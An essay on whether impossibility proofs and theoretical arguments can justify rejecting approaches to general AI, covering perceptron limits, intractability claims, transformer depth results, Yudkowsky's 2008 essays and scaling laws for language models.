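Judging a research programme by its record takes decades, and its supporters can always ask for more time. A mathematical proof could settle the question sooner. If general intelligence requires the ability to perform some task, and no system of a certain kind can perform it, then no system of that kind can be generally intelligent. A critic with such a proof could reject the approach without a rival theory or a long list of failures.

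Mathematicians have proved limits on neural networks, but people have often concluded much more than the proofs support. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that a simple kind of network cannot do certain tasks at any practical size, and many AI researchers took this to be the end of neural networks in general.

### What Minsky and Papert studied

Their perceptron looks at a black figure on a white grid and answers yes or no. It works in two stages. First, many small tests each look at part of the grid and output 1 or 0. One test might ask whether a particular square is black, and another whether three particular squares are all black. The second stage multiplies the output φ of each test by a weight α and adds up the results. For a figure X, the perceptron answers yes if

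α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

where θ is the threshold. The designer chooses the tests in advance, often at random, and training changes only the weights and the threshold.

If the tests were unrestricted, there would be no limit to prove, because a single test could look at the whole grid and do the entire task, and the second stage would only have to pass on the answer. Minsky and Papert therefore limited either the number of squares each test may look at or the distance between those squares. They called the largest number of squares that any test looks at the perceptron's order.

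Some tasks are surprisingly easy under these limits. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A black figure on a white background is therefore not convex if a white point lies on the line between two black points. A perceptron can check for this using tests that look at only three points each, so it can recognise convex figures.

### Exclusive-or

The simplest limit appears when a single threshold unit receives two inputs directly, each either 0 or 1. Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Suppose the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four requirements:

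- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last requirement. No weights meet all the requirements, so no training method or faster computer can find them. Failed experiments could not establish this, however many there were, because some weights would always remain untried.

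But two extra units remove the problem. The first, h₁, outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, so it detects that at least one input is active. The second, h₂, outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, so it detects that both are. The final unit outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

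Units such as h₁ and h₂, which lie between the input and the output, are called hidden units. The same design works for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd. A network with n inputs needs n hidden units for this design. The first switches on when at least one input is active, the second when at least two are, and so on. Their output weights are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If three inputs are active, the first three hidden units switch on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are active, the sum is 0.

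Minsky and Papert proved that any perceptron that computes parity must have at least one test that depends on every square. The network just described meets this requirement because each of its hidden units receives every input, so the theorem does not rule out building it.

### Connectedness

A figure is connected if all its black parts join up. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron cannot recognise connected figures in general if each of its tests depends only on what lies inside a circle of some fixed diameter. They called such perceptrons diameter-limited.

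The proof needs only four figures, each several times longer than that diameter. One way to draw them is to start with three long horizontal lines, one above another. At the left end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom line. Another stroke does the same at the right end. This gives four combinations:

- X₀₀: both strokes join the middle line to the top one, so the bottom line is separate.
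- X₁₀: the left stroke joins middle and bottom, and the right stroke joins middle and top, so the figure is connected.
- X₀₁: the left stroke joins middle and top, and the right stroke joins middle and bottom, so the figure is connected.
- X₁₁: both strokes join the middle line to the bottom one, so the top line is separate.

No single test covers both ends of such a long figure. Moving the left stroke down therefore changes the weighted sum by the same amount, a, whatever is at the right end. Moving the right stroke down changes it by some amount b, whatever is at the left. Let s be the weighted sum for X₀₀ minus the threshold. To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron needs s ≤ 0, s + a > 0, s + b > 0 and s + a + b ≤ 0. The first two inequalities imply that a is positive, so s + a + b is greater than s + b, which is already above zero. A perceptron that classifies the first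 three figures correctly will therefore wrongly classify X₁₁ as connected.

This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure as the two inputs. A perceptron with wider tests could handle these figures, but it would fail on longer ones.

Limiting how many squares each test can look at, instead of how far apart they can be, does not help much. For connectedness, that number, called the perceptron's order, must grow at least in proportion to the cube root of the total number of squares, as Liu (2023) explains in *Reading Perceptrons*, a modern restatement of the mathematics. Minsky and Papert found that on a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges are joined, some tests would have to look at many hundreds of squares.

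An ordinary program that works step by step can do the task easily. It starts at one black square, marks every black square it can reach through neighbouring ones, and checks whether any are still unmarked. The book also describes a small robot that moves around the grid and decides whether the figure is connected. According to Liu, the robot needs to store only two locations at a time, however large the grid is.

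David Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt on the perceptron, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block wrote that it was virtually impossible to tell by looking which was which. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of what people see at a glance, but a weak one of it as a complete model of intelligence, because people can trace the lines with a finger to find out which pattern is connected.

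### How a judgement became a proof

The theorems covered perceptrons with only one layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt and others were already studying networks with more. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" (quoted in Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). But they also called it an important research problem to explain or reject this judgement, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about how such networks learn.

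Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could overcome the limits. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to illustrate the weakness of a single layer and noted that several layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a reliable way to train them. When the output is wrong, it is easy to tell whether the output unit's sum should have been higher or lower, but much harder to tell what a hidden unit should have done. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried for years to train several layers at once. He later told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that he left neural networks mainly for this reason.

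Olazaran's history gives good reasons to doubt the claim that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research by itself. Minsky came close to making that claim in an interview published in 1981, when he recalled that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book "put a stop to those". But by the mid-1960s, Widrow's group had already turned to signal processing, where its methods were more successful. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its neural network funding in 1966 and moved to symbolic robotics. Rosenblatt was struggling to get money for large machines well before the book appeared in 1969. He had also published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, which included training the earlier layers and separating a figure from its background, a problem closely related to connectedness.

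When the book appeared, few people were in a position to answer it. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but he died in a boating accident in 1971. Block's review, which argued that the possibilities of more complex networks were mostly unexplored, was the main reply from Rosenblatt's side. Meanwhile, symbolic AI was growing, with generous military funding and access to the best computers. Most AI researchers had little reason to separate the theorems from the authors' opinions, since both favored the kind of work they were already doing.

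Minsky and Papert's recollections changed over time. In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert wrote that AI researchers had appropriated *Perceptrons* as proof that such networks were "universally bad", although more than half of the book reported favourable findings. The neural network researcher Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT when the book came out, wrote however that Minsky and Papert had themselves promoted sweeping conclusions about the whole field. Olazaran suspects that both men had an interest in softening the message once the field had recovered.

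Olazaran believes that scientific controversies end through rhetoric and the balance of power rather than through better evidence. This probably goes too far. The repeated failure to train several layers was a real reason for pessimism, and people who left the field because of it were not irrational. But a new idea could remove this practical difficulty, whereas a theorem would have been permanent. By treating the two as one result, researchers made the case against neural networks look far more final than it was.

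### What backpropagation changed

Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, gave researchers a practical way to train the hidden layers. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on its output and doesn't show which change would help. Later networks replaced the jump with a smoother response, which lets backpropagation calculate how to adjust the weights in every layer.

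This removed one of the book's practical objections. Minsky and Papert had pointed out that there are astronomically many possible tests that look at a large part of the grid, so a modest random selection would hardly include the useful ones. They were right about perceptrons whose first stage is random, but a network trained by backpropagation adjusts its own tests, so it doesn't need a random selection to include the useful ones.

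Rosenblatt had shown that if any setting of a perceptron's weights solves a problem, his training procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. Backpropagation offers no such guarantee and can settle on a poor solution, but engineers found that it usually works well enough. Minsky and Papert had themselves explained that the guarantee was of little use, because a machine that tried every possible setting in turn would also succeed eventually but might take far too long.

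The theorems remain true, except possibly one about infinite grids. Liu found a mistake in its proof, but it may still be correct, and nothing else in the book depends on it. But some of the results apply only to a particular kind of first stage. For example, if each test checks only whether all the squares in some set are black, the weights needed for parity at least double with every square added to the grid. With 30 squares, the largest weight has to be over 500 million to separate odd from even by a fixed margin. The network of hidden threshold units described above computes parity with output weights of +1 and −1.

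### A proof against learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They said they had proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable with any present or future machine-learning method. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to carry out.

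The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect perfect data, in which each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, no longer than a certain limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. For example, if 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in a given situation, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do a little better. The engineer only has to find such a program some of the time.

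Van Rooij and colleagues compare this with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples that each consist of an input and a label, 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but in 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved a result from which it follows that the problem is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

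1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, and repeat the process several times to make a mistake unlikely.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the learning method cannot exist. The impossibility depends on an unproved but widely believed assumption related to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades, however impressive it may look, will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations.

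Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, including sources that have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on samples from those unrelated sources without contradiction. The proof works only if the method has to learn from every source a fast program could imitate. In that case, it shows that no fast method can learn from all of them, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

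To show that the proof must contain a mistake, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the task of labelling photographs in the ImageNet collection. The mathematics would stay the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn this task, although neural networks learned it in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones. The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. For example, finding values that make a logical formula true is hard in general but easy when each clause has only two terms.

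One possible repair to the proof starts from the idea that people with enough paper can carry out any procedure, including procedures whose results cannot be predicted from examples. Someone might, for instance, encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy replies that leaving the key out of the data makes the problem unnatural, since another person could not predict the result either. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. Anyone repairing the proof would also have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it has no structure a suitable learning method could exploit.

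Human behaviour seems to have such structure. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance, and language models do far better than chance at predicting the next word a person wrote. This is strong evidence that ordinary human writing is not one of the hard cases in the theorem, though it doesn't show that a machine can learn everything people do.

The theorem does support a smaller claim, that nobody can promise success without a method that is certain to work in reasonable time. Van Rooij and colleagues make this argument partly in answer to people who call AGI inevitable. No general guarantee of this kind exists, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. But a lack of guarantees is normal in engineering, and backpropagation came without one too.

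Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an objection from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced human beings. If no physical process could do so in a reasonable time, their existence would be an almost unbelievable accident, unless P = NP. This is a good objection to the claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any means, but it is weaker against the claim that learning from recorded behaviour is intractable, because evolution had billions of years and did not work from a record of what people do.

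The same paper sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit claimed. A task may be impossible for any computer, possible but too slow, impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data, or beyond what the network can represent. Some critics instead deny that human language is computational at all. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about something stronger. Each kind of limit requires different evidence. The exclusive-or proof is about representation because it shows that the right weights do not exist. A proof about learning would have to show that they exist but that no practical method can find them.

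### Transformers and the number of steps

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have a proven limit on what they can represent, much like the perceptron's. A transformer produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential steps for each token whether the question is easy or hard. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if a transformer answers immediately and the numbers inside it have limited precision, a network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can do anything it can. The threshold network may become much wider as the text gets longer, but not deeper.

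A model under this limit can still compute parity, which needs only one hidden layer of threshold units, but it probably cannot compute connectedness. If a text lists many points and the links between them, a model with a fixed number of layers probably cannot always tell whether a path leads from one point to another. As the list grows, the path may need more steps than the model has layers. This conclusion is only probable because it rests on another widely believed assumption about what threshold networks cannot do.

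The limit changes when the model writes out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so each one gives it another pass through all the layers. For example, to find the parity of 1011, a model can go through the digits and write "odd, odd, even, odd". At each step it only has to combine the last word it wrote with the next digit, using exclusive-or. It can similarly follow a path through a set of links by writing down each point it reaches.

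In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, again under some technical assumptions. If the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include nearly every task for which anyone has a practical program.

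Adding layers also helps. In 2025 the same researchers showed that a transformer can solve the path problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. This works because each round of computation can double the distance covered. The network can identify points two links apart after one round, four after two rounds, and eight after three. Ten rounds are enough for paths of 1,024 links.

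The 2023 theorem therefore has little bearing on current language models, which routinely write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The later results show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, so such models could still fail. A longer chain also gives the model more chances to go wrong, which is the basis of LeCun's argument that errors compound as a model writes.

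### Four conditions

A theorem can justify rejecting an approach to AGI without an alternative if it meets four conditions:

- It covers the versions of the approach that people would actually build.
- General intelligence requires the task that the theorem rules out.
- The limit applies at realistic sizes, and to the cases that actually arise.
- Human beings are not bound by the same limit.

Readers of *Perceptrons* most often overlooked the first condition. Block complained that a single-layer perceptron was not what an enthusiast would consider typical, and Widrow said that his group had been working on far more sophisticated networks. A critic should therefore ask defenders which systems they have in mind before applying a theorem to them. If defenders escape the theorem by adding a component that solves the whole problem, they should accept that the theorem still counts against their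 earlier system.

Deciding whether intelligence requires a task is often harder than deciding whether a machine can do it. Nobody needs to know at a glance whether a photograph has an odd number of dots. Following a route on a map is a more reasonable requirement, but a system could meet it by running an ordinary program, just as people use calculators. Imitating people is not obviously required either, since a chess program can beat every human player without choosing the moves a human would.

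The condition about size matters because a theorem about growth may be irrelevant to the problems people have. Suppose the computation a task requires grows as 2 to the power n/1,000, where n is the size of the problem. The task is formally intractable, but at size 5,000 it requires only 32 times as much computation as at the start. Minsky and Papert handled this better than most, because they calculated what a perceptron would need on a grid of 100 by 100 squares.

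Alan Turing's best-known theorem shows why the comparison with people is necessary. In 1936 he proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This limits every digital computer, but there is no evidence that people can solve the problem either, so the theorem gives no reason to think that computers cannot match people. The physicist Roger Penrose has used a related theorem, by Kurt Gödel, to argue that human thought goes beyond what such machines can do. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose suggests that thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine can perform. Supporting this claim requires evidence about people, which a theorem about machines cannot provide.

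A critic in 1969 could have met all four conditions by choosing a narrow enough target. The diameter-limited perceptron cannot reliably determine whether all the parts of a long figure are connected. People sometimes need to know this, and they can find out by tracing the lines with a finger. The perceptron fails once the figure is a few times longer than the area that one test covers. That was sufficient reason to reject it as a complete design for general intelligence, even if nobody had known how to build anything better, but it was not a reason to reject a network with another layer.

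## What case must be made that an approach will work

Critics rarely have proof that an approach cannot work, and more often argue that its supporters have not shown that it will. Both sides then need a standard for what would count as showing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a demanding one in a series of essays in 2008. Neural networks had then achieved little beyond doing well in contests in reading handwritten digits, so their later success is a good test of his standard.

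### Reasoning from another approach's failure

In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky attacked an argument he often heard for neural networks, which people also called "connectionist" AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers spent decades on AI that used logic, and it did not produce general intelligence.
2. So intelligence is not logical.
3. Neural networks are not logical.
4. So neural networks will produce general intelligence.

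The second step treats the failure of a whole system as evidence against one feature of it. Yudkowsky compared this to unplugging a computer. The computer stops working, but that doesn't show that it has the wrong processor or that a better computer would run without electricity. Similarly, logic might belong in a successful AI system even if every logic-based system so far has lacked something else it needed.

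The last step works only if logic and neural networks are the sole options. Yudkowsky wrote that the failure of AI technique number 283 is no reason to adopt number 420, because someone can always ask about number 59,832. One of his examples that fit neither category was Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects and use probability theory to work out how likely each one is. Another was a robot that learned to run in about a minute. About twenty simulated neurons controlled it, each with its own equation, and the robot's builders knew exactly how they worked.

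He added that thirty years of work on neural networks had also failed to produce general intelligence. He drew no conclusion from this, but if decades of failure count against logic, they also count against neural networks.

These objections are sound, though the argument he attacked has a little merit. Suppose exactly one approach will lead to AGI, and we give symbolic AI a 40% chance of being it, neural networks 20%, and everything else, including ideas nobody has had yet, 40%. If we learn for certain that symbolic AI will not work, the chance for neural networks rises to 20/60, or 33%, and the chance for everything else rises to 67%. Neural networks are then a little more likely to succeed than before, but they will still probably fail.

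### Rejecting symbolic AI on theoretical grounds

In the same essay, Yudkowsky said the usual kind of symbolic AI would not yield general intelligence even on a computer "the size of the moon". He said this conclusion followed from his own view of intelligence, and that the record of failed programs was not even suggestive evidence for it. He was making the strongest kind of claim against an approach, and he had no working alternative.

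He gave some of his reasons in another essay that year. A program that stores the statements "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" can conclude that Socrates is mortal, but a person has already completed most of the task by recognising Socrates, deciding that "human" is a useful category and typing in the statements. Logic also doesn't determine which of countless valid inferences the program should draw first. And long chains of logic need premises that are almost never wrong. If each step is reliable 999 times in 1,000, a chain of ten steps is right 99% of the time, while a chain of a million steps is practically certain to contain an error. Logic therefore works well for checking the design of a computer chip, whose transistors hardly ever fail, but much less well for reasoning about people.

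Anyone can check these points without knowing Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence, and they are good evidence that a database of logical statements is not enough on its own. They don't establish the claim about the moon, because symbolic programs can also use heuristics to choose their inferences and attach probabilities to their statements. To show that no such program could be enough, a critic needs a theory of what general intelligence requires.

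A theory can justify rejecting an approach even if nobody has built anything from it. Engineers can reject designs for perpetual motion machines without first building a better engine, because energy is conserved. But physicists have tested the conservation of energy in a huge number of other cases, whereas nobody had tested Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated AI with him that year, similarly questioned his confidence that a few deep insights could transform AI. If Yudkowsky had "such revolutionary clues", Hanson wrote, "why can't he tell us?" The exchange appears in their collected debate.

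An untested theory can be a good reason for its author to work on something else. Other people have less reason to rely on it until they can examine it and test it on other cases. Neural networks are one obvious case, and Yudkowsky's expectations about them did not turn out well.

### What supporters have to explain

A prima facie case for an approach is enough evidence to justify the claim that it will work, unless someone rebuts that evidence. Yudkowsky's essays suggest he thought such a case should begin with a description of what the method does.

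Yudkowsky's *Selling Nonapples* (2008) uses the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks as an example. Brooks controlled robots with many small modules that reacted to their surroundings, without a central plan or a model of the world. When a robot's leg hit an obstacle, a module lifted the leg higher. Yudkowsky objected that this approach consists mostly of things to leave out. He imagined a wagon maker whose wooden wagons keep catching fire, and who announces that he will build them from "nonwood" instead. The wagon maker may be right to give up wood, but he still has to choose another material.

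Yudkowsky preferred the work of Sebastian Thrun, who designed a programming language with built-in tools for handling probabilities and learning from examples. Thrun used it to program a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines of code, and said that comparable systems usually needed at least a hundred times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to Brooks, whose company sold many robot vacuum cleaners that, as far as Yudkowsky knew, worked on Brooks's principles.

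A reader called Yvain replied that "not X" can be useful advice if X is a trap that people keep falling into. This matters for critics who have no alternative. Yudkowsky's objection applies only to someone who offers the absence of wood as a wagon design, so it does not apply to a critic who warns that wooden wagons burn.

Supporters also have to explain why their method should produce intelligence. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", another essay in the collected debate, Yudkowsky wanted them to go through the mental operations step by step and to say what they meant by intelligence without pointing to human beings. He listed five plans that avoid doing this:

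- Buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
- Wait for the internet to become complex enough to be intelligent.
- Give a computer a very large number of common-sense facts.
- Scan a human brain and copy it part by part.
- Evolve an intelligent program by imitating natural selection.

He granted that the last two would eventually work with enough time and resources, although evolution might need a computer the size of the moon. So even in 2008 he did not think that understanding was strictly necessary. But in *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008) he wrote, "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't." He added caveats, including that nobody can be sure what a search will find before running it. The sentence is still too strong, because whether a design works does not depend on how much its designer knows. The same essay has a better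 rule, that people whose evidence is only good enough to make them right six times in ten should claim 60% confidence.

Symbolic AI would have passed much of this test. Newell and Simon could describe every operation of the General Problem Solver and explain why its method tends to solve puzzles, but they could not show that the method would extend to everything else people do. Explaining how a program works is much easier than explaining why it should become generally intelligent, and only the second explanation supports a claim that the approach is sufficient.

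An explanation of how an approach works may be clear and correct for the examples already studied but leave out something that harder problems require. Supporters can reduce this risk by predicting how well the approach will do on new tasks before they try it. The Wright brothers, whom Yudkowsky admired for working from an understanding of lift, could calculate whether their aeroplane would fly and then test the prediction.

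### Resemblance to the brain

Many people have expected neural networks to be intelligent because they resemble the brain. Yudkowsky's *Failure By Analogy* (2008) compares this to building a flying machine with flapping wings because birds flap theirs. He suggested asking how surprised one could reasonably be if such an expectation failed. Astronomers could reasonably be shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, but an inventor could not if his mechanical bird stayed on the ground.

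A network trained by backpropagation roughly resembles the brain in having many simple units with adjustable connections. Yudkowsky thought the resemblance went no further, and compared it to the resemblance between a voodoo doll and its victim. He also asked why people always compared these networks to the human brain rather than an earthworm's. An earthworm has connected neurons too, so that feature alone cannot explain why people are so much more intelligent than earthworms.

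The argument that a system will work because it resembles the brain is stronger when the resemblance is closer. A copy that reproduced everything relevant in a human brain ought to think as a human does, which is why Yudkowsky accepted the plan to copy a brain. But it is hard to know what is relevant. The brain also proves that a physical system can have general intelligence, which rebuts the claim that no machine could. It doesn't show, however, that a particular network is enough like the brain to have general intelligence too.

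### Universality theorems

Supporters of neural networks can also appeal to a theorem. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, if it has enough hidden units. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result the same year.

The idea is easiest to see with a single input x between 0 and 1. One threshold unit switches on when x is greater than a, and another when x is greater than a larger number b. Subtracting the second from the first gives a block that equals 1 when x is between a and b, and 0 elsewhere. The network can add up blocks of different heights to build a staircase that follows any continuous curve. For example, 100 blocks, each 0.01 wide, can follow the curve x² to within 0.01.

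This theorem is a weaker argument for neural networks than it sounds, because a network may need an enormous number of units. With ten inputs, each divided into 100 parts, this method takes 100¹⁰ blocks, or a hundred billion billion. Many functions need far fewer, but the theorem does not identify them. Nor does it show that training will find the right weights, or how many examples that would take. A table that stored an answer for each block would be just as universal, but nobody expects it to be intelligent.

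Symbol systems are universal too, so universality gives no reason to prefer either approach. Programmers call a system in which everything is possible but nothing is easy a "Turing tarpit", a phrase Yudkowsky borrowed in *Selling Nonapples*. A universality theorem is useful for little more than refuting the claim that no network could represent the necessary function, in the way that no single threshold unit can represent exclusive-or.

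### Scaling laws

The case for large language models has relied much more on measured trends. The best-known trends are in a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave a probability of p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and developers average this over a long text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

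In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, training text and computing power. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters (mainly the network's weights) lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as there was enough text.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text:

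L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, since even the best possible model could not always predict what a writer would say next. The second is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited training text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula |
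|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla (imaginary) | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 |

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the new analysis, training it with about as much computing power as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but learned from almost five times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests. The imaginary model in the last row would take about a hundred times as much computing power as Chinchilla, because the computing power needed for training grows with N × D. The extra computing power would roughly halve the part of the loss that developers can reduce, from 0.25 to 0.12.

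The later study also corrected the earlier one on how to use additional computing power. The 2020 results implied that developers with ten times as much computing power should make their models about 5.5 times as large and train them on only 1.8 times as much text. The 2022 results implied that they should increase each by a factor of about 3.2. Someone who had trusted the earlier trend would have correctly expected loss to keep falling, but would have chosen a less effective way to lower it.

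Researchers have also used scaling laws to make the kind of successful new prediction that Lakatos asked for. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The researchers did this without knowing what computations GPT-4 would use.

### From loss to ability

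For AGI, a low loss matters only as a sign of what a model can do. Ability can rise suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds in 11% of attempts, and at 95% it succeeds in 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because tests like this give no credit for partial success. Even if they are right, predicting when a model will be able to do a task requires knowing how its accuracy on each step changes as the loss falls.

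One reason to expect lower loss to bring more ability is that ability helps with prediction. Being able to do the mathematics, for instance, helps a model predict the next line of a proof. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most of the varied methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a network to predict or compress a very large amount of data (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). This begins to explain the link between loss and ability, but it isn't enough to predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

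According to OpenAI figures reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), its models' loss on a private collection of computer code was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and they began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI found out afterwards that 0.76 was low enough for this, and researchers could not have worked it out from the scaling formula in 2022.

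Pachocki proposed that companies use perplexity to agree on limits to AI progress. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, responded in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, which researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability, according to The Rupture Brief's account of Kaplan's figures. The main difference is that OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering.

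Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives o1 nearly the same score on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. It also found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first such reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals about thirteen months of progress, and a forecast based on loss alone would have missed the entire gap.

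Other evidence suggests this was not an isolated case. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

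Trends in ability can change too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before. Extending the earlier trend from that point would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. Progress can also slow without warning, in which case extending the trend would predict too much.

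### Deep learning as a test

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, came fairly close to the first plan on Yudkowsky's list. Researchers obtained far more computing power and ran the best neural network algorithms they had. They also found better designs and much more data, and they understood how training reduces error. But they had no step-by-step account of the mental operations that would produce intelligence, and they still don't, although the resulting models write programs and prove theorems.

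These results therefore did not require the kind of understanding Yudkowsky asked for. People can make up for a missing or mistaken explanation if they have a way to try things and measure the results. The label of the wakefulness drug modafinil states that its mechanism is unknown, but doctors prescribe it because trials showed that it works. The Montgolfier brothers thought that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted their balloons, but they could see that the balloons rose.

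When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* reposted the essay for discussion, a reader made this objection, replying that people can build things they don't understand and that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though nobody understands them.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's standard is still defensible. Even if an approach can succeed without understanding, it may be unreasonable to expect it to. In 2008 nobody had published the scaling laws for language models, and neural networks could do very little. It was reasonable then not to believe that they would lead to general intelligence, even though they later did so well. But anyone who took the same lack of understanding as proof that they would fail was committing what Papert called the unthinkable fallacy.

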